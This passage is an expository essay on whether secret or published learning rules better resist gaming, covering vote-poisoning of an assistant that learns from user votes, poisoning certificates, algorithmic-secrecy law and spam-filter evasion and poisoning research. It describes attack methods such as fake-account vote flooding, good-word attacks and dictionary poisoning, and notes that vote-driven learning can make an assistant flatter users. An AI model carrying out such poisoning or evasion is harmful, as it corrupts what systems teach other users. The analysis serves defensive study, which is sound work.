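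The current vote count is more useful to an attacker than the cap. An attacker who knows that A leads by 200 can register exactly 201 accounts, while one who doesn't know may register too few or far too many. The vote count is part of the learned state, so an operator can hide it and still publish the whole rule. On obscure questions, the lead also matters more than the cap. If only ten honest people have voted, six for A and four for B, three hostile accounts are enough to put B ahead, even under the strictest possible cap.

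Under a majority rule, an attacker with 200 accounts can't change the assistant's reply, but one with 201 can switch it entirely to B. If the assistant instead gives each reply in proportion to its votes, twenty capped accounts raise B's share from 40% to about 41%, and twenty uncapped ones raise it to 80%. Every attack has some effect under this rule, but one that adds few votes has only a small effect. The drawback is that the assistant keeps giving many users the less popular reply.

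Something similar holds for Hedge. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (2021) describes a result by Amir and colleagues for settings where honest feedback follows a stable pattern and an attacker falsifies some of the feedback. The falsifications increase the regret of a version of Hedge by at most an amount proportional to their total size, C. If each false vote changes one loss by at most 1, twenty accounts can add at most 20 to C with one vote each, but up to 2,000 with 100 votes each.

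### Certificates against an attacker who watches

Most learning systems adjust many numbers at once, and an attacker can watch the effect of each false data point before choosing the next. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate an upper limit, which they call a certificate, on the damage such an attacker can do. They assume the attacker sees everything the learner has done so far, and they place no limit on its knowledge because attackers can often infer hidden parameters by querying a system. Publishing the learning rule therefore doesn't weaken the certificate.

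They also assume that each data point has a fixed probability of being poisoned and that a poisoned point must stay within a set range. A simple case shows why these limits are enough. Suppose a system keeps a running average of ratings from 1 to 5, honest ratings average 4, and 2% of all ratings come from an attacker. The attacker does the most damage by rating everything 1, which pulls the long-run average down to 3.94. Knowing the system's code doesn't help, because the attacker still can't give a rating below 1 or supply more than 2% of the ratings.

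For more complicated learners, Bose and colleagues treat the attack as a sequence of moves between states, where a state is the current setting of the learner's parameters, θ. They choose a function λ that assigns a number to each state. For every state and every permitted poisoned point, they add the damage in that state, ℓ(θ), to the expected change in λ at the next step:

ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ).

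The largest value of this sum is an upper limit on the attacker's average damage, because the changes in λ cancel out over a long run and only the damage is left. Any λ gives a valid limit, and a computer can search for one that gives a low limit.

The operator can also use the certificate to choose a safer learning rule. Bose and colleagues looked for settings that performed well on clean data and had a low certified limit on damage. They tested these settings on estimating averages, telling pairs of images apart (such as handwritten 1s from 7s), and predicting how helpful people would rate a chatbot's answers. In the image tests, they poisoned 1% to 5% of the data. They tried three attacks, two of which used the learner's current parameters, and all three did less damage than the certified limit. Poorly chosen settings left the learner much more vulnerable. If the operator published its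 settings, outsiders could use the same certificates to spot poor choices.

The learners in these tests were simple. Even the one that rated chatbot answers was a linear formula applied to features from an existing language model, and Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work. They also take the share of poisoned data as given, so the certificate is useful only to an operator that has another way to keep the attacker's share small. In the voting example, a cap of one vote per account keeps twenty hostile accounts at about 2% of all votes, which is inside the range they tested. Without a cap, the same accounts supply two thirds.

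### What the theorems leave out

Caps and certificates apply to accounts or data points, but the operator wants to limit each person's influence. If an account costs ten cents, the 201 accounts that overturn the vote cost about $20. No learning algorithm can fix this, because fake accounts can vote just as honest users do. The operator has to make accounts harder to get, for example by charging for them or checking identities.

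The theorems also take the feedback signal as given. If users tend to vote for the reply that flatters them, Hedge will learn to flatter even without an attacker. Its regret will still be at most 59, because regret is calculated from votes, not from the quality of the advice.

Hedge is harder to apply to large models. It keeps a weight for every option, which Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi note can take too much computation when there are very many options, although shortcuts exist for some problems. The bound on regret also becomes useless. A learner can't lose more than once per round, so the bound is informative only when it is smaller than the number of rounds. For a model with 27 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, N is the number of possible settings and ln N is about 300 billion, so the bound exceeds the number of rounds until the model has played about 150 billion of them.

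An operator can still apply the theory to a smaller decision by training ten versions of a model, by any method, and using Hedge to choose among them during deployment. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected regret compared with the best of the ten would be at most about 107, even if the operator published the selection rule. The guarantee wouldn't cover the training, so if poisoned data had damaged all ten versions in the same way, there would be no good version to choose.

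## When does publishing a rule lead people to game it?

In the lending game of the previous section, an applicant who opened a credit card to look more creditworthy was no more likely to repay than before. Operators who keep their rules secret usually cite this kind of change, arguing that people who know what a rule rewards will supply it without deserving the reward. The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, found this argument across government and business. The US Internal Revenue Service, for example, hides the formula that selects tax returns for audit and the scores it produces. Credit bureaus and police forces make the same argument, as do search engines fighting spam.

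### The argument for secrecy

An operator usually cares about something it can't observe, such as whether a loan applicant will repay. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) calls this the key characteristic. The operator has to use proxies instead, such as the applicant's number of late payments. Almost any rule relies on proxies in this way. The argument for secrecy also requires that people who know the proxy can change it without changing the key characteristic, that the resulting bad decisions do more harm than publication does good, and that secrecy prevents those decisions.

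Each of these later steps can fail separately. According to Cofone and Strandburg, people who defend secrecy rarely spell out the comparison of harm and benefit. Bambauer and Zarsky describe secrecy as one of several countermoves. A designer can instead collect more data, make the model more complex, change it often, or rely on facts that people can't easily alter.

Bambauer and Zarsky argue that gaming has both harms and benefits. It usually makes decisions less accurate and wastes effort, and some groups are less able or willing to do it than others. But it also gives people some control over how others judge them. Van den Boom's *The right to game AI-systems* goes further and defends gaming as a legitimate way to contest decisions about insurance, health and welfare.

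### Four conditions for harmful gaming

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, give four conditions that must all hold before a disclosure can seriously increase harmful gaming:

1. The proxy is loose, so people can do well on it without having the quality it stands for.
2. The disclosure concerns something people can change to get a better result.
3. The change is worth its cost to them.
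4. The change doesn't make them any more deserving.

One of their examples is a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it accepts anyone who has volunteered for ten hours, publishing the rule encourages people to game it. If it requires ten hours a week for five years, few people will put in 2,600 hours just to get the job, and most who do will be people the charity wants. The fourth condition excludes two other responses to a published rule. A job applicant who takes a course in the required software becomes a better candidate. An applicant who removes hints of her gender from her CV, because the system wrongly marks women down, corrects the system's mistake.

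In the two-reply assistant, votes are a loose proxy for helpfulness, and extra votes from an attacker don't make a reply more helpful. The first and fourth conditions therefore hold whatever the operator discloses about the votes.

Suppose the operator first announces that it learns from votes. Voting is easy and quick, so the other two conditions may hold as well. But anyone who sees the thumbs-up button can already guess that votes are used, so an attacker learns almost nothing from the announcement. The four conditions are necessary for a disclosure to do harm but not sufficient, because the disclosure must also tell people something they couldn't easily guess. Honest users may even vote more carefully once they know their votes matter.

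The operator might also publish how it weights votes, including the cap. In the earlier example with a cap of five, an attacker who knew the cap needed 200 accounts instead of 1,000. If accounts cost $10 each, publishing the cap cuts the price of the attack from $10,000 to $2,000, which would tempt someone who expects to gain $5,000. If accounts cost ten cents, the price falls from $100 to $20, and the same person would attack in either case. Publishing the cap therefore matters only when the attacker's expected gain lies between the two prices.

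The case for secrecy is strongest when the operator decides which accounts to ignore. Suppose it discards votes from accounts less than 30 days old. An attacker who knows this can open accounts a month early at almost no extra cost, and the delay doesn't make their votes any more honest. All four conditions hold, and the 30-day cutoff isn't obvious, although an attacker can find it by trial and error. The case would be weaker if the operator ignored accounts without a paid subscription, because knowing about that filter doesn't make subscriptions any cheaper.

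Cofone and Strandburg developed their conditions for decisions about individuals, and one of their claims doesn't hold for systems that learn from use. They say that nobody can game the choice of training data, because the designer controls it entirely. That is true of a lender that trains a model once on old loans, but the assistant's training data are votes, which anyone can supply. A voter who games the rule may also change the answer that every other user sees, whereas a loan applicant who does so gets only one undeserved loan. Applying the third condition therefore means comparing the effort and expense of gaming with everything an attacker can gain from those other users.

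They also argue that complex rules are hard to game because people can't tell which combination of changes would help. This protection weakens when people share what they learn. Uber drivers used online communities to work out together how to game the company's system, and Uber had to keep closing the loopholes.

### Putting a price on transparency

Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, measure the harm from openness by dividing a designer's error when the algorithm is public by the error when it is secret. In one of their examples, a hiring committee judges candidates by letters of recommendation, and each professor wants the committee to think somewhat better of a student than the student deserves.

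Let X be a student's true quality and Θ the amount the professor would like to add to it. The committee sorts students into a fixed number of groups and tries to minimize its squared error in estimating X, while the professor wants the estimate to be close to X + Θ. Both quantities follow bell curves. The committee knows how much professors exaggerate in general, but not how much any one of them does. Akyol and colleagues show that the professor's best letter then reports X + αΘ, where

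α = (√(1 + 4(r + ρ)) − 1) / (2(r + ρ)).

Here r is the variance of the desired exaggeration, and ρ is its covariance with true quality, both relative to the variance of quality. If the desired exaggeration varies as much as students' quality and is uncorrelated with it, then r = 1, ρ = 0 and α is about 0.62. Professors then add only about 62% of the exaggeration they would like, because the committee discounts letters more heavily when they carry more exaggeration.

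When the variance of quality is 1, the committee's error with two groups rises from 0.36 to 0.54, so the price of transparency is about 1.5. With four groups, the error rises from 0.12 to 0.36, and the price is about 3.1. Sorting into more groups would make honest letters more useful, so the committee loses more to exaggeration. The theory is an approximation that works better with more groups, so the figure for two groups is rougher.

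These prices depend on the assumption that everyone tells the truth when the rule is secret. Openness therefore can't reduce the error in this model, so the price is never less than 1. The assumption is doubtful even for letters of recommendation, since a professor can exaggerate without knowing how the committee reads them.

### When openness pays

*Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that a firm can gain by publishing its algorithm even if everyone games part of it. In the paper's model, a firm judges job applicants on a qualification and a trait. The qualification, such as education, makes people better at the job and is easier for talented applicants to get. The trait, such as wearing glasses, is only correlated with talent. Applicants don't know which trait the algorithm uses if it is secret, but once it is public they all acquire the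 trait with almost no effort, which makes it useless to the firm.

Suppose 100 people apply for temporary jobs that pay $1,000, and half of them are talented. A talented worker brings in $1,500, and the others bring in nothing. A course adds $500 to what any worker brings in. The course costs talented applicants $500 in money and effort, and the others $1,200. Of the talented applicants, 80% wear glasses, compared with 20% of the others.

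| | Secret algorithm | Public algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| People hired | 40 talented, 10 others | 50 talented |
| Hired people who took the course | None | All |
| Firm's profit | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Applicants' pay minus course costs | $50,000 | $25,000 |

If the firm keeps its algorithm secret, it hires the people with glasses. Talented applicants skip the course because they already have a good chance of getting the job. Once the algorithm is public, everyone wears glasses, so talented applicants have to take the course to stand out. The others don't take it, because it costs them $1,200 and the job pays only $1,000. The firm gains, but even the talented applicants lose as a group, since their total falls from $40,000 to $25,000.

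The result depends on the cost of the course. If it cost the talented more than $1,000, nobody would take it. The firm couldn't tell applicants apart and would hire none, because the average applicant would bring in only $750. Both sides would then be better off with secrecy. Wang and colleagues also find that both sides can prefer openness when the course costs every applicant a moderate amount and improves their work enough.

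Wang and colleagues find that when a firm's secret trait predicts talent better, publishing the rule can benefit the firm over a wider range of course costs, because talented applicants who can rely on the trait have little reason to improve. But where the firm's gain comes from a general rise in skills, the course must also add more to make up for losing such a trait.

The firm's gain from publishing depends partly on how applicants behave when the rule is secret. The example has another stable outcome, in which talented applicants take the course anyway and the firm makes $50,000 without publishing the rule. Wang and colleagues assume that applicants settle on the outcome they prefer, in which nobody takes the course.

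Publishing the rule can help in this model only because applicants can become better workers. The owner of 200 fake accounts has no similar option, because more votes don't improve a reply. But a shop that wants the assistant to recommend its products can improve them. If the operator's rule rewards better products, publishing the rule may help everyone.

### Leaving people to guess

People try to work out secret rules, and they often get them slightly wrong. In Germany, volunteers donated their credit data to a project that tried to reverse-engineer the scoring formula of Schufa, a credit bureau. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when applicants act on such guesses. It defines the price of opacity as a firm's error when people have to guess its rule, minus its error when they know the rule.

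When a rule is secret, small errors in guessing it can have large effects. Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose honest credit score is at least 650. It knows that applicants can add up to 50 points by cosmetic means, so it requires a score of 700. If the requirement is public, everyone who started at 650 or above can reach it, nobody else can, and the lender makes no mistakes. If the requirement is secret and applicants believe it is 695, those below 695 raise their scores to exactly 695 if they can, and those already between 695 and 699 do nothing. Because of this five-point error, the lender rejects everyone who started between 650 and 699, all of whom it wanted to approve.

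Ghalme and colleagues tested the idea on about 20,000 loan applications from Prosper, a site where people lend to one another. They simulated applicants who learned the lender's rule from a sample of its past decisions. With small samples, secrecy added about nine percentage points to the lender's error, and the lender wrongly rejected about half of the qualified applicants. Even when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions, secrecy added about four points.

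They also used the site's social network to simulate what particular people could learn from their contacts. One applicant would have got a loan without changing her application. But the lender had refused all but one of her contacts, so she misjudged the rule, changed her application and was turned down. Secrecy therefore harms people more when they know few successful applicants.

These results depend on a lender that expects applicants to know its rule but hides it from them. Ghalme and colleagues show that a lender who could predict applicants' guesses about the rule could learn a suitable one, and that secrecy sometimes reduces errors. The harm also falls on people the lender would like to accept, whereas the operator of the assistant has no reason to mind if the owner of fake accounts guesses wrongly.

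### Whose interest does secrecy serve?

The models so far assume that an operator wants good decisions and chooses secrecy or openness to get them. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) doubt that operators always want good decisions. They see a principal-agent problem, in which the operator (the agent) acts on behalf of the public (the principal), which can't see how well the operator is doing the job. Public agencies clearly act for the public, and Cofone and Strandburg argue that private lenders, employers and landlords do too when the law gives them duties such as not discriminating. That argument is harder to make for a general assistant that suggests recipes than for one that screens tenants.

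Operators' interests can differ from the public's when they design a rule. Better rules cost operators money, while the harm from bad decisions often falls on other people. Operators also tend to fix the errors they will be blamed for. Cofone and Strandburg cite a finding that 99.4% to 99.9% of predictions by PredPol, a crime-forecasting program, were false alarms, depending on the type of crime. Police departments complain if such a program misses a crime, but the people it wrongly flags have no say.

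Publishing a rule can expose its operator to lawsuits, criticism and competition, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Operators therefore have a motive to exaggerate the danger of gaming and the value of their trade secrets, even if both concerns are partly real. Secrecy can also hide bias. Amazon trained an experimental CV-screening tool on past hiring decisions that favored men, and the tool put women at a disadvantage. Nobody outside the company could have seen this from a single rejection.

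Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with a system's errors, which an operator can report without revealing the rule. These include false positives, which give people benefits they don't deserve, and false negatives, which deny people benefits they do deserve. The pattern of errors would then determine how much more the operator must disclose or explain.

| Errors | Likely explanation | What should follow |
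|---|---|---|
| Few, for every group | Careful design | Publish, unless the operator shows an unusual risk of gaming or a real commercial need |
| Many, of both kinds | Neglect | Publish in detail |
| A moderate number, evenly spread | Neglect, or a sensible limit on spending | Publish what people can't game, and check the rest |
| A moderate number, mostly of one kind or worse for some groups | Self-serving or biased design | Require the operator to justify the pattern and disclose more |

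An average error rate can hide the last pattern. A system that is wrong 10% of the time might be wrong for 3% of a group that makes up 78% of applicants and for 35% of everyone else. An operator that already tolerates many false positives also isn't very convincing when it cites gaming as a reason for secrecy, because gaming produces false positives too.

The operator of the two-reply assistant could have experts judge a sample of its answers, then report how often it gave the worse reply, by subject and language. This would reveal neglect fairly cheaply, but it would be less conclusive than for a fixed system, because the figures go out of date whenever the assistant learns and a sample is unlikely to include the one obscure question an attacker has targeted. Cofone and Strandburg say that error patterns don't help people game a system. In a system that learns from votes, however, very detailed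 figures might help them a little by showing where honest votes are scarce.

### The reply for firms

A firm can argue that a good learning rule is expensive to develop and cheap to copy. It may take months of experiments to learn how to distinguish edits that programmers kept because the code was good from edits they kept because they were in a hurry. If rivals can read the resulting rule, firms have less reason to pay for such experiments. Cofone and Strandburg accept this argument most readily for accurate commercial systems. They reject it when a government has already paid for the work, and they doubt it when a firm could recover its investment through patents, copyright or a head start.

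They also note that a firm's advantage often comes from data it collects as a by-product of its business, which rivals can't get. If so, publishing the rule gives away less than the firm claims. But a small company may have a better rule and much less data than its largest competitor. If the small company publishes its rule, the competitor can apply it to far more users, so a disclosure requirement could hurt small companies most. This is a reason to keep the rule from competitors, but not from auditors.

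Firms have a stronger case for secrecy when the people trying to game a rule aren't ordinary applicants. Cofone and Strandburg quote an argument that disclosure could do more harm by helping spammers or hackers than good by exposing unfair discrimination on a platform. Someone who wants a loan would game the lender's rule only once or twice, and may decide that it isn't worth the trouble. A spammer can study a rule once, use what it reveals through thousands of accounts, and sell the method to others, which makes the third condition much easier to meet.

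The case for publishing inaccurate rules in detail is also weaker when attackers may game them. Cofone and Strandburg argue that gaming hardly matters when a rule makes many errors, since someone who games it may be correcting a mistake. That is reasonable for loan applicants, some of whom the lender wrongly refused, but an attacker on the assistant pushes every answer in the same direction. If the assistant gives the worse of two medical replies half the time, an attacker who sells the worse treatment can make it do so every time.

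Accurate rules can be easy to game too. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of police who identify gang members by watching who enters the gang's secret hideout. The method works very well until the gang learns of it and moves. Most accurate proxies are hard to game because people can't easily change the proxy without changing the quality it indicates, but a gang can meet anywhere. An operator might similarly catch fake accounts because one attacker registers them all through the same network provider. Once the operator publishes that clue, the attacker can switch providers and keep the fake accounts.

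## What have spam filters shown about secret learning rules?

Spammers have spent more than twenty years trying to get around filters that learn from the mail people receive. Some of these filters are open, so anyone can read exactly how they learn, but Google has published only an outline of how Gmail's filter learns. Researchers have attacked open filters in experiments, and Google has described some real attacks on Gmail's.

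### How a filter learns from marked mail

In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham popularized the basic method, which combines the spam probabilities of individual words. He reported that a filter using only this method missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones. SpamBayes, a free filter that volunteers built on this idea, splits each message into words and other fragments and keeps a score between 0 and 1 for each.

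Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting machine learning to subvert your spam filter*, explain how it calculates the scores. A word's raw score p is the share of spam that contains the word, divided by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate mail that contains it. SpamBayes then pulls the raw score toward a neutral starting value x, so that a rare word doesn't count for too much:

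f = (s·x + n·p) / (s + n).

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s is how many messages the starting value, x, counts as. If x is 0.5 and s is 1, a word seen in one spam message and no legitimate ones scores 0.75, and a word seen in nine spam messages and no legitimate ones scores 0.95. If "invoice" appears in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5 of 5,000 spam messages, it scores about 0.1.

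SpamBayes judges a new message by combining the scores of its most informative words into two numbers, one for its resemblance to spam and one for its resemblance to legitimate mail. According to SpamBayes' *Background Reading*, the filter labels the message "unsure" if both numbers are high or both are low. When a user marks a message as spam or legitimate, the filter adds it to the counts, which slightly changes the score of every word in it. The formula and the training schedule are the learning rule, and the table of word scores is the learned state.

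### What the open filters publish and Google withholds

SpamAssassin, another free filter, gives each message points under hundreds of hand-written rules and keeps learned word scores. It can train itself without waiting for users, and its documentation gives the exact conditions. By default, the filter trains on a message as legitimate if it scores below 0.1 points and as spam if it scores above 12, including at least 3 from the header and 3 from the body. The learned word scores don't count toward these totals, so they can't determine what the filter learns next.

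A spammer can install a copy of SpamAssassin and adjust a message until it scores fewer than 0.1 points. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes how a spammer might use such a message. A spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at single words treats the two as identical, so if it learns that the first message is legitimate, it will be more likely to let the second through.

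A spammer's copy of an open filter doesn't contain the word scores that someone else's filter has learned. Graham pointed out in *Will Filters Kill Spam?* that a filter calculates these scores from the mail each user receives. The most innocent words in a person's mail are often the names of friends and terms from work, which a spammer can't easily discover. The learned state of an open filter therefore functions partly as a cryptographic key does. It differs for every user and changes with every round of training.

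Gmail learns from all its users together. In *The War Against Spam*, a short paper from around 2007, Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen say that clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" feed into a reputation score for each sender, and that Gmail immediately labels mail from senders with very low scores as spam. The paper doesn't give the formula or the thresholds, or explain how Gmail treats spam that users don't report. If fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, a poorly designed filter would count the unreported copies as examples of good mail. The paper says only that Google uses "a number of heuristics" to avoid this.

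Secrecy also made it harder for Gmail users to find legitimate mail that had been wrongly blocked. Google could have helped them by sorting each user's spam folder by spam score, which would have grouped the doubtful cases together. It decided against this because spammers regularly send test messages to their own accounts and would have learned how close each one came to getting through.

### What a spammer can learn by testing

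Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how useful such tests are. They trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled. One used naive Bayes, the family of methods that includes Graham's, and the other used maximum entropy, which sets the word weights differently and missed 31% less spam. Both filters are linear, meaning they add up the weights of the words in a message and compare the total with a threshold.

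The simulated spammer tried to disguise spam by adding words typical of legitimate mail. Without feedback, it had to guess these words, for example by choosing words common in news articles but rare in spam. With feedback, it could find them systematically. It changed a legitimate message into a spam message one word at a time until the filter blocked it, which produced a message that was only just blocked. It then added dictionary words to that message one by one, and any word that got the message delivered was a good word. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

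| Method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess, no test messages | 112 words | 149 words |
| First good words found | 59 words, after 3,083 tests | 20 words, after 4,262 tests |
| Best words found | 29 words, after 61,982 tests | 9 words, after 68,987 tests |

The filter that was more accurate on ordinary mail was easier to fool once the spammer could test it, because it relied more heavily on a few words. Whether testing is worthwhile depends on how much spam the spammer could then deliver. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million spams delivered, but think even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

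The guesses in the first row also show that hiding the type of filter can hinder a spammer. The news articles that gave the best list against naive Bayes gave a poor one against maximum entropy, where the spammer would have needed 735 words instead of 149. A spammer who knew the type could train a similar filter and find out which list to use. Hiding the type could thus make a guessed disguise up to five times as long in this experiment, but a spammer who can send test messages doesn't need to know the type.

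In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek looked for the fewest changes that would disguise one particular message. They proved that for a linear filter that only checks whether words are present, finding out whether a given word can ever affect the verdict may take an impractical amount of computation. But a spammer facing such a filter can always find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a manageable number of tests. Against the Hotmail filters, the median number of tests ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list, and the disguises usually needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum. The method failed to get started in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other.

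*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended the result to a much wider family of filters. For some of these, the number of tests a spammer needs to reconstruct the filter grows exponentially with the number of features it uses, but the number needed to get past it does not. Spammers can therefore get past a filter even if its operator keeps the details secret.

John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the open filter POPFile, had similarly found that testing words against a filter worked better than guessing them. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the messages got through. He then added a web bug, a remote image that tells the sender when the message is opened, and trained a second filter on the results. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that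 could get his spam delivered. Graham-Cumming calls both attacks poisoning, although they work mainly by finding words that the filter already trusts. The second attack fails if the mail program blocks remote images, because the spammer can no longer see which messages arrived.

That defence hides the outcome of each attempt, and POPFile's code can stay public. Barreno and colleagues also recommend limiting feedback, but warn that no operator can eliminate it. On a free webmail service, a spammer can open an account and check which messages reach its inbox.

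The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. Their attacks cut the amount of spam the filters blocked by 63% to 99.9%. After retraining on 5,000 recent messages that included disguised spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. Much like changing a key, retraining made what the spammer had learned useless. But the spammer in this test kept using the old word list, and Lowd and Meek say they can only hope that operators retrain faster than spammers find new words.

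### Poisoning SpamBayes

Frequent retraining also gives attackers more chances to influence what the filter learns. Nelson and colleagues studied an organization that retrains SpamBayes every week on all the mail it receives. They assumed that the attacker could write the body of an email but not its header, and that the filter would always learn from the attack emails correctly labeled as spam. The attacker wanted the filter to block legitimate mail, either to drive users to switch it off or to stop a company from receiving a rival's bid.

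The attack emails contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. Suppose the organization in the earlier example receives 100 of them, all containing "invoice". The word would then appear in 105 of 5,100 spam messages, and its score would rise from about 0.1 to 0.67. The scores of most other words in people's mail would rise too. When the attacker controlled 1% of about 10,000 training messages, SpamBayes classified 36% of legitimate mail as spam or unsure.

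Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence that tests each new message before the filter learns from it. It trains one small filter with the message and one without, compares their mistakes on a set of messages with known labels, and discards the message if it causes too many extra mistakes. Barreno and colleagues later tested this defence on smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% from the attacker. The table shows how much legitimate mail SpamBayes still recognized.

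| Words in the attack emails | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 95% |
| An English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| 90,000 common words from internet newsgroups | 47% | 95% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 95% |

The defence caught all of these attack emails, but it also rejected about 3% of harmless messages and made training roughly a hundred times slower. An alternative defence moved the filter's thresholds to fit the new scores. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder but left almost all the spam in the "unsure" category.

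Neither defence reliably stops an attacker who wants to block one particular email. The attacker fills the attack emails with words the target is likely to contain, such as the names of a competitor and its products. When the attacker guessed half the words, SpamBayes recognized the target as legitimate only 5.8% of the time, and the first defence raised this to 19%. The test messages are rarely similar to an email that hasn't arrived yet, so the damage doesn't show up in them.

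Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm, out of the same caution that led Shannon to assume the enemy knows the cipher. The attacker needs very little of that knowledge, only a guess that the filter scores words and learns from incoming spam, as many filters do. Knowing the victim's vocabulary is much more useful. Attacks did considerably more damage when they added words from newsgroup posts, which contain slang and misspellings that a dictionary lacks. To make these attacks harder, an organization would therefore gain more by protecting its mail than by hiding the algorithm.

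These results also qualify Graham-Cumming's view that poisoning is "either impractical or defeatable". He needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spams through by weakening the scores of spammy words. Blocking legitimate mail takes far fewer messages and no feedback. The attack that Nelson and colleagues tested is easy to spot, since 2% of the messages contained several times as many words as all the others together, but they expected attackers could adapt it to evade a size check.

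### The attempts to skew Gmail's filter

In 2018, Elie Bursztein, who worked on protecting Google's services from abuse, described large-scale attacks on Gmail's mostly secret spam filter. He said that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

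The spammers didn't need to know Google's formula to try this. The button is on every user's screen, and Taylor and colleagues had already said that Google learns from it. Secrecy about the rest of the rule evidently didn't deter them. It may have made them waste effort or choose the wrong accounts, but Bursztein doesn't say how much any of the attempts changed the filter, so there is no way to tell whether secrecy or some other defence limited the damage.

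Bursztein recommends several countermeasures, some against spammers who test the filter and some against those who try to skew it. These countermeasures differ in how much they depend on secrecy.

| Countermeasure | Used against | Would it survive publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Give little feedback, and give it late | Testing | The policy would, but the details of each verdict must stay hidden |
| Limit how often anyone can test | Testing | Yes |
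| Combine several kinds of detection | Testing | Partly |
| Limit how much each user contributes to training | Skewing | Yes |
| Compare the new filter with the previous one | Skewing | Yes |
| Require correct answers on a trusted test set | Skewing | Yes, if the examples stay private |

The first measure needs secrecy most, because it means withholding detailed error codes and confidence values, which reveal the learned state. Google could still announce that it withholds them without making spammers' tests any more informative. Combining several detectors helps even when spammers know about all of them, because a message has to get past every detector at once. But Bursztein's list of Gmail's detectors ends with "a few other secret techniques", and some of those may depend on spammers not knowing what to avoid.

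Limits on testing also encourage spammers to get more accounts. Bursztein describes busy black markets in accounts and internet addresses, and Taylor and colleagues had seen spammers pay people to solve the puzzles meant to stop automatic sign-ups. The limit on each user's share of the training data has the same weakness as the vote caps discussed earlier, because it applies to accounts and not to people.

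Google can compare a new filter with the old one by running it silently on the same mail and looking at where their verdicts differ. A spammer who knows about this check still has to change the filter's verdicts to gain anything, and the check measures those changes. A spammer might try to shift the filter so slowly that no single comparison looks alarming. The trusted test set, which Bursztein calls a golden dataset, guards against this because it doesn't drift with the filter. Google could describe how it builds the set, but a spammer who had the examples themselves could target mail that doesn't resemble any of them.

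### Do published rules wear out faster?

SpamAssassin's developers have argued about secrecy for years, mostly over their hand-written rules, which aren't learned but show how quickly spammers react to what they can read. In a discussion on SpamAssassin's *Rules Project* page, the contributor Loren Wilton says that a rule posted on the users' mailing list usually loses about 80% of its effectiveness within 16 hours. But rules that anyone can read by downloading the software don't seem to lose effectiveness in the same way. Wilton gives no measurements, but if the observation is right, whether a rule is public matters less than whether spammers notice it.

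*The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (Mason, 2005) reports measurements for a single rule. The rule recognized a peculiarity in how some messages marked the boundaries between their parts, and it matched about 17% of the project's spam and no legitimate mail. It appeared in the public code in May 2004 and in a released version that September. Its effectiveness held roughly steady for the first four months and then declined slowly, but in May 2005 it was still catching a good portion of spam. Mason, one of the project's developers, chose it to show that some successful rules can last, so it is probably not typical. He suspects it lasted because many spammers used pirated software they couldn't update and cared more about getting past AOL, then a huge email provider.

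AOL's experience suggests that secrecy doesn't keep determined spammers out for long. Its filter recognized mass mailings by comparing fingerprints of messages, and AOL kept the method secret. Spammers began adding random text so that every copy had a different fingerprint. SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* reports that the documentation for one spamming program described this feature as a way to beat AOL. Until they saw it, SpamAssassin's developers had assumed that spammers were responding to similar open filters. The developers think the spammers worked out AOL's method by trial and error, perhaps with test accounts.

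Mason accepts that secrecy can help fight spam, and would keep information secret if it were needed to convict a spammer. For ordinary rules he prefers openness and fast updates, partly because openness lets more people contribute. SpamAssassin still works this way. Its developers released version 4.0.2 in August 2025, and the project's report describes rules that change continuously through volunteers' contributions and automated processing of their mail. The report also mentions frequent attempts to flood one of the project's servers with traffic to knock it offline, which requires no knowledge of the rules.

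The experiments used linear filters from the 2000s, and by 2018 Gmail was combining a linear filter with a neural network and a reputation system, so the number of test messages that Lowd and Meek needed is weak evidence of how many a spammer would need today. Most of the other evidence is historical, and no controlled study has compared an open filter with a secret one of equal quality. Gmail has far more users than SpamBayes ever had, which gives it more reports to learn from and makes it a more valuable target. If it blocks more spam, secrecy is only one possible reason. A fair test would run the same filter at two providers of similar size, publish its learning rule at only one of them, and give real spammers about a year to respond.

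## What have search engines and recommendation feeds shown?

Search engines and social media feeds decide what people see first, while a spam filter mostly decides whether a message gets through. A shop or musician near the top can earn a good deal from it, so many honest people study the ranking rules, as spammers do. Google told a federal court in January 2026 that fighting spam depends on obscurity, whereas in August X (formerly Twitter) published the code and weights that rank its main feed.

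### How clicks change a ranking

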